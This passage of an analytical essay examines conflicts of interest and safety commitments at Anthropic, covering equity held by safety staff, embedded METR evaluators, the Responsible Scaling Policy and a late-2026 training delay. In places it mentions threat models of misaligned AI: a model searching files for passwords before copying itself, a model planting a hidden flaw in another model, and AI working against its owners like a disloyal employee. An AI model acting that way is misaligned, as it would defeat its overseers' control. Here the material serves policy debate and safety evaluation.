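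He weighed this against security, freedom in his later career, his family, and the good he could do by donating the money. He said that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He would therefore accept the equity for now, keep thinking about it, and give it up if his view of the costs or his role changed.

Few people are as candid about money as Carlsmith, but his plan means he will have to decide whether to give up the equity when he already has it, or is close to having it. If Anthropic does well, the equity will become more valuable as its models become more powerful, so it will be hardest to give up when his independence matters most. A commitment in advance, for example to divest if he takes any role in release decisions, would be easier to trust.

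Carlsmith also separated four norms that people tend to run together:

1. No employee of a frontier AI company holds equity, and everyone gets cash.
2. Safety staff get cash, and their total pay stays comparable to other people's.
3. Safety staff simply earn substantially less than their colleagues.
4. Companies change nothing, but safety staff face informal pressure to turn down their equity.

He worried that the third option would push strong researchers who care about both safety and money towards making models more capable. The fourth could presumably do the same. Scholl's 2024 post proposed the second, which requires very little of anyone except the employer. But his question to Carlsmith, who could not set Anthropic's pay policy, came closer to the fourth, which has the worst side effects of all the options.

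An Anthropic employee went further than Carlsmith and said his equity in the company barely affected his decisions. He had made a binding pledge to give half of it to charity, and he could not recall thinking about its value when he argued internally for commercially costly measures. He added that he would want Anthropic to succeed even if he had no equity, because other employees' much larger holdings would fund similar causes. He thought his social and professional surroundings distorted his judgement far more than his equity did. Someone replied that not noticing a bias is poor evidence of not having one, and he accepted that outsiders need not believe him.

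He may well be right about the surroundings. But a company can change how it pays people much more easily than it can change whom they live and eat lunch with. One commenter sensibly concluded that people should refuse the equity and also plan for the social pressure.

### Evaluators from outside

Anthropic has since accepted Scholl's principle for people it does not employ. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and wrote that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, though it can require redactions.

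Donors pay for METR's work. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, but it uses significant amounts of free access to their models. METR is not short of money. Its *Updates* for August 2026 reported commitments of around $71 million in six months.

The first results show that an evaluator on these terms can disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A longer report published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic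 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

Assessors can have other conflicts of interest even if they own no shares. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's disclosure that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

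Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with ties this close would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. The last criticism is the most serious, because an auditor whose client can end its access has a reason to be lenient, even if someone else pays its staff.

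In November 2026, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. METR refuses company money for its work there, but its refusal doesn't bind the other three.

Neither company appears to have changed how it pays its own evaluators. The outsiders can publish a warning but can't stop a release, and the people who can stop one still own shares.

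## Why does Scholl distrust Anthropic's safety commitments?

A company can restrain the people who decide on a release, even if they own shares, by promising in advance what it will do. Anthropic has published such promises since 2023, but Scholl thinks they are worded too loosely to restrain anyone much. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the judgement of Anthropic's staff, and he isn't confident in that either.

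### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

One grievance concerns a promise that Anthropic may never have made. Many people who worried about AI risk believed the company had agreed not to advance the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. According to the post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (June 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic, the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke with Amodei in October 2022, remembered a more detailed version, in which Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first.

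In March 2024, Anthropic launched Claude 3 and advertised that its largest version, Opus, "outperforms its peers" on most of the common benchmarks. *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* (2024), a LessWrong post, pointed out that nearly all the comparisons were with the original, year-old GPT-4. A newer GPT-4 scored higher than Opus on every benchmark for which both had results. Opus was probably better on a set of graduate-level science questions, but nobody had yet tried those on the newer GPT-4.

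The main critic in the comments was aysja, Scholl's co-author on the canary post. Aysja argued that Anthropic had misled people whether or not Opus beat its rivals. If it didn't, the advertising was misleading, and if it did, Anthropic was pushing the frontier after implying that it wouldn't. Aysja admitted knowing of no public statement in which Anthropic had ruled out doing so. The evidence aysja gave included podcast remarks by Amodei and a leaked pitch to investors, which predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Aysja later explained that the impression that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier had really come from its employees, and that citing particular ones had seemed bad form.

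Another commenter argued that if Amodei had told investors he hoped for an insurmountable lead, and told Moskovitz he would avoid a meaningful one, one of those claims looked like a lie. Gwern saw no direct contradiction, because a company could hold back its best model and still deter rivals. Anyone who spent $10 billion to overtake it would risk seeing it release the better model or cut its prices. A sceptic found it hard to believe that investors had put in billions on the understanding that Anthropic would never sell a substantially better product than its main competitor.

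An Anthropic employee, evidently Evan Hubinger, gave a different account in the Claude 3 thread. Before joining, he had tried to understand the company's strategy and never got the impression that it would avoid advancing the state of the art. He remembered a "more amorphous" strategy of thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. A commenter under *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* later reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it was released.

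That answer weakens the defence that Claude 3 had hardly advanced anything, but it doesn't settle what Amodei said in 2022. Moskovitz's and Gwern's accounts are similar enough that he probably did describe some such plan, though describing a plan in conversation is not the same as committing to it. One commenter guessed that Anthropic changed course around the time ChatGPT came out in late 2022, which seems the most plausible explanation. Even so, Anthropic had fifteen months between ChatGPT and Claude 3 to correct the impression. A commenter who defended the launch agreed that the company had benefited from that impression.

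### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Hubinger thought the strategy had since become more explicit, because Anthropic now had a published Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that tied safety measures to how dangerous its models appeared in tests. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic would run the full set of tests whenever "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. Some thresholds were numerical. For example, the threshold for the danger that a model might operate and copy itself without human help was passing at least half of a set of tasks.

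Around September 2024, an Anthropic employee wrote on LessWrong that most colleagues avoided discussing these matters in public because doing so was exhausting and a loud minority was hostile. Scholl guessed that these discussions were stressful mostly because Anthropic's plan was so hard to defend. He wrote that the company was trying to build a mind vastly smarter than any human, and planned to ensure this went well by doing "periodic vibe checks to see whether their staff feel sketched out yet".

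Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, thought this summary was unfair to Anthropic and presumed to know its employees' psychology, but had "some kind of grain of truth". Joseph Miller called it an obvious straw man that made the argument easy to dismiss, but thought the underlying point was "basically correct". He added drily that Anthropic's strategy also included lobbying against part of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Anthropic had opposed letting the state enforce the bill's requirements before any harm occurred.

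Scholl conceded that summarizing the whole policy in one sentence was probably rude and a mistake, but he still thought the summary was fair. As he understood it, Anthropic relied mostly on red-teaming. Nobody understands models well enough to check directly for the properties that matter, so red-teamers test for distant proxies. For example, they might test whether a model can search a computer's files for passwords, which it might need to do before copying itself to other machines. Scholl thought evaluators learned little more from the results than how "broadly sketchy-seeming" the model was. He also thought Anthropic had described its planned responses with so many "weasel words and caveats" that the policy barely constrained it. He granted that the process was more involved than a typical vibe check, but expected its conclusions to be about as sound.

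His point about proxies is stronger for capable models than for weak ones. If a model has to find passwords to copy itself, then a model that can't find them can't copy itself, and failing the test is good evidence of safety. A model that passes may or may not be dangerous, so once models start passing these tests, the company has to use its judgement.

If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the policy told Anthropic to pause training and "conduct a thorough analysis to determine whether the evaluation was overly conservative". These instructions worried aysja most. If a model inserted a hidden flaw into another model, some employees might see a serious danger and others a fluke, and a long enough pause could kill the company. So aysja expected Anthropic to keep deciding to continue unless the evidence of danger was unequivocal. Nick Joseph, a senior Anthropic employee,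 had said that the policy relied on people interpreting it in good faith. For these reasons, aysja wrote that "it really is, at the end of the day, a vibe check" and denied that Scholl had attacked a straw man.

Calling the policy a "vibe check" is still unfair to the part that set numbers, and it ignores the promise to pause first and analyse afterwards. But precise rules had problems too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding evaluation, against 38% for Claude 3 Opus, but fell short of the fourfold increase that would have required the full tests. A commenter under *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* thought it wild that a model could nearly double its score on such a relevant test without reaching the threshold. From cases like this, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it needed more discretion, and critics could reasonably conclude that nobody yet knew how to write a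 policy that deserved much trust.

Scholl also cited an interview in which Amodei said the policy "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Scholl took Amodei to be saying explicitly that he liked such policies partly because they constrained scaling so little. A perfectly targeted safety rule would also slow scaling only where necessary, so the remark counts against Anthropic only if the tests miss real dangers.

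In early 2025, the argument turned to whether governments should write such rules into law. Scholl doubted that regulation modelled on the RSP would help. But he found it odd to claim that it was too early to regulate when Anthropic was trying to automate AI research as soon as possible and Amodei expected ASL-4 systems between 2025 and 2028. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic replied that he had never said it was a bad time to regulate, and that he and many colleagues had publicly supported SB 1047. He favoured rules about liability and general frameworks, and opposed rules that prescribed exact tests while the science was still immature.

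Anthropic meanwhile kept revising the policy. After a rewrite in October 2024, a critic complained that responses were now triggered by an internal judgement, which the document mostly didn't describe, rather than by a test score. Others accused Anthropic of quietly dropping earlier promises, such as defining each safety level before training models at the level below. When someone suggested in 2025 that Anthropic had not specified its ASL-4 thresholds, Hubinger called this false. He named the two thresholds, for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research, and said Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before releasing it.

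Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, moved away from hard commitments altogether. An Anthropic employee who explained the change in a personal capacity expected it to upset some people. The employee pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself.

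This concedes much of what Scholl and aysja had been saying since 2024. A policy that Anthropic openly describes as revisable is more honest than one that outsiders mistake for a binding promise. Outsiders can plan for it to change, but they also have less to hold the company to.

### "Responsible", "reasonable" and "almost entirely"

Scholl objects to the word "responsible" in the policy's name. He explained why in 2024, after Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a scenario in which "relatively reasonable" developers were too rushed to take proper care. Scholl accepted that reducing the risk substantially might be impossible, in which case the best available move would be to make disaster slightly less likely. But he distinguished a plan that was "marginally less disastrous" from one that was reasonable in an absolute sense, and he thought building a superintelligence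 without erring much on the side of caution was usually the first kind.

Shlegeris replied that it made sense to call people reasonable if they were minimising total risk, even if other people's mistakes had put them in a bad position. Scholl agreed that they should minimise risk, but thought they also needed to say how bad the position was, so that nobody would conclude they had things under control. He argued that AI companies have little incentive to say this, and that talk of relative improvements makes it easier for them to hide the absolute danger. Shlegeris called this "very fair".

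The choice of word could affect policy. Around the start of 2025, Scholl defended critics' attention to particular companies by arguing that governments would be more inclined to treat companies that seemed responsible like "tech startups" than like "private citizens building WMDs." This worry is plausible, especially for the company with the best reputation. Legislators need to know whether Anthropic is careful enough, while someone comparing employers may only need to know that it is more careful than its rivals.

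Scholl used aviation as an absolute standard for AI safety. In a 2024 exchange with Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, he said it was plausible that there wasn't enough time to become as confident in powerful AI systems as people typically are in a single airplane. He found this horrifying, and very different from the risks humanity normally accepts from engineering. He said estimates of AI risk were mostly remarks like "I don't know man, probably some double digit chance of extinction".

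Shlegeris agreed that the situation was horrifying and inconsistent with how cautiously people treat airplanes. Greenblatt objected to the engineering comparison. An airplane has a huge number of parts that engineers can understand and test, and the main task is to keep failure rates low. An AI system might be one black box with access to some tools, and the main fear is that it will work against its owners. He thought this made AI safety more like guarding against a disloyal employee. Scholl answered that not being able to prevent disloyal AI was "a skill issue, not an inherent property of the domain", and that alignment research had traditionally aimed to acquire that skill.

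Greenblatt also thought that developers could probably make a case for keeping the risk to around 1–5% while using very powerful black-box systems, if they took fairly expensive precautions. He could imagine accepting that risk if, for example, a war was imminent, but he still called it horrifying. The three men therefore disagreed more about which methods suited the situation than about how dangerous it was. Greenblatt's point about methods is good, but the aviation standard of acceptable risk is still relevant, since passengers would refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing even if its engines were hard to understand.

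Scholl made a similar complaint about confidence in 2025, after an Anthropic researcher wrote that the company's planned work could "almost entirely mitigate" one risk even without further breakthroughs. The risk was that Anthropic would unwittingly put misaligned AI agents, about as capable as human experts, in a position to cause severe harm. Scholl found the post helpful for understanding Anthropic's strategy, but thought it gave little reason to expect the strategy to work, and called the claim "wildly overconfident". The claim excluded systems far more capable than people, but it was still very strong for a plan that nobody had yet tested on the systems it was meant for.

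### Does Amodei mean well?

If a safety policy leaves most decisions to the company's leaders, their motives matter. In 2025, Raemon wrote that Amodei and Anthropic's other leaders were "at least reasonably earnestly trying to do good things within their worldview". Scholl replied that this was probably true of most people, including most of those who had done the greatest harm in history. A worldview can guide people's choices, but people can also invent one to justify what they already wanted to do, so he suggested checking whether the worldview was coherent.

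Raemon agreed with the literal claim but not with what it seemed to imply. He thought Amodei was better understood as someone truly worried about misuse who did not believe alignment was very hard than as a generic chief executive who followed incentives and made up reasons later. He was only moderately confident in this view. Scholl accepted that Amodei cared about misuse but wouldn't say that Amodei "believed" alignment was easy, because Amodei would probably have mentioned any real arguments for that by now. Raemon did not think this point mattered much to his own view.

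Scholl's inference is weak, because people often act on beliefs they have never defended in writing, and an executive may have commercial or political reasons to keep quiet. The missing argument is a better reason to doubt that Amodei is right about alignment than to doubt that he is sincere. Outsiders can ask for the argument without first judging his motives, since a sincere leader with a poor argument could be just as dangerous as a cynical one.

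Around the start of 2025, someone demanded that Anthropic's critics either produce a numerical model showing that supporting the company was a bad bet or admit they were confused. Scholl answered that some ethical considerations were hard to quantify, such as the rule of thumb that people should try to imagine how others would react to learning of an action before taking it. In Anthropic's case, he said, others would learn that the company was trying to build minds vastly smarter than any person, with a double-digit percent chance of killing everyone.

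Nathan Helm-Burger objected that technology leaders had already announced roughly this to the world, and nobody had rioted. He also thought it made no sense to single out Anthropic while OpenAI and DeepMind were still operating. Another commenter asked whether Scholl's test would have predicted worldwide riots against the inventors of nuclear weapons. These replies show that public outrage is a poor measure of danger, but not that the public consents. Many people have presumably never heard the claim, or don't believe the companies mean it.

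Knight Lee liked the test but thought Anthropic might pass it. By Lee's figures, the world was spending about $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, so a company that put similar effort into both would speed up safety far more. An extra $1 billion on each would multiply safety spending by eleven and raise capabilities spending by 0.5%. This is the best argument for Anthropic in the exchange, but it assumes that the company adds only its own spending to the capabilities total. If a strong new model from Anthropic makes its competitors spend more or move faster, the effect on safety relative to capabilities could be much worse than Lee's figures suggest.

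### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

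These steps are some evidence against aysja's prediction that only unequivocal signs of danger would make Anthropic stop. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and a company that cared only about its commercial position would be unlikely to volunteer for one. But the pause was short, Anthropic chose its length, and Anthropic will also judge when the filters are good enough to resume general release.

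The direct effect on the pace of AI may be very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of its length. If they are right, most of the benefit will have to come from the security and alignment work Anthropic does before January.
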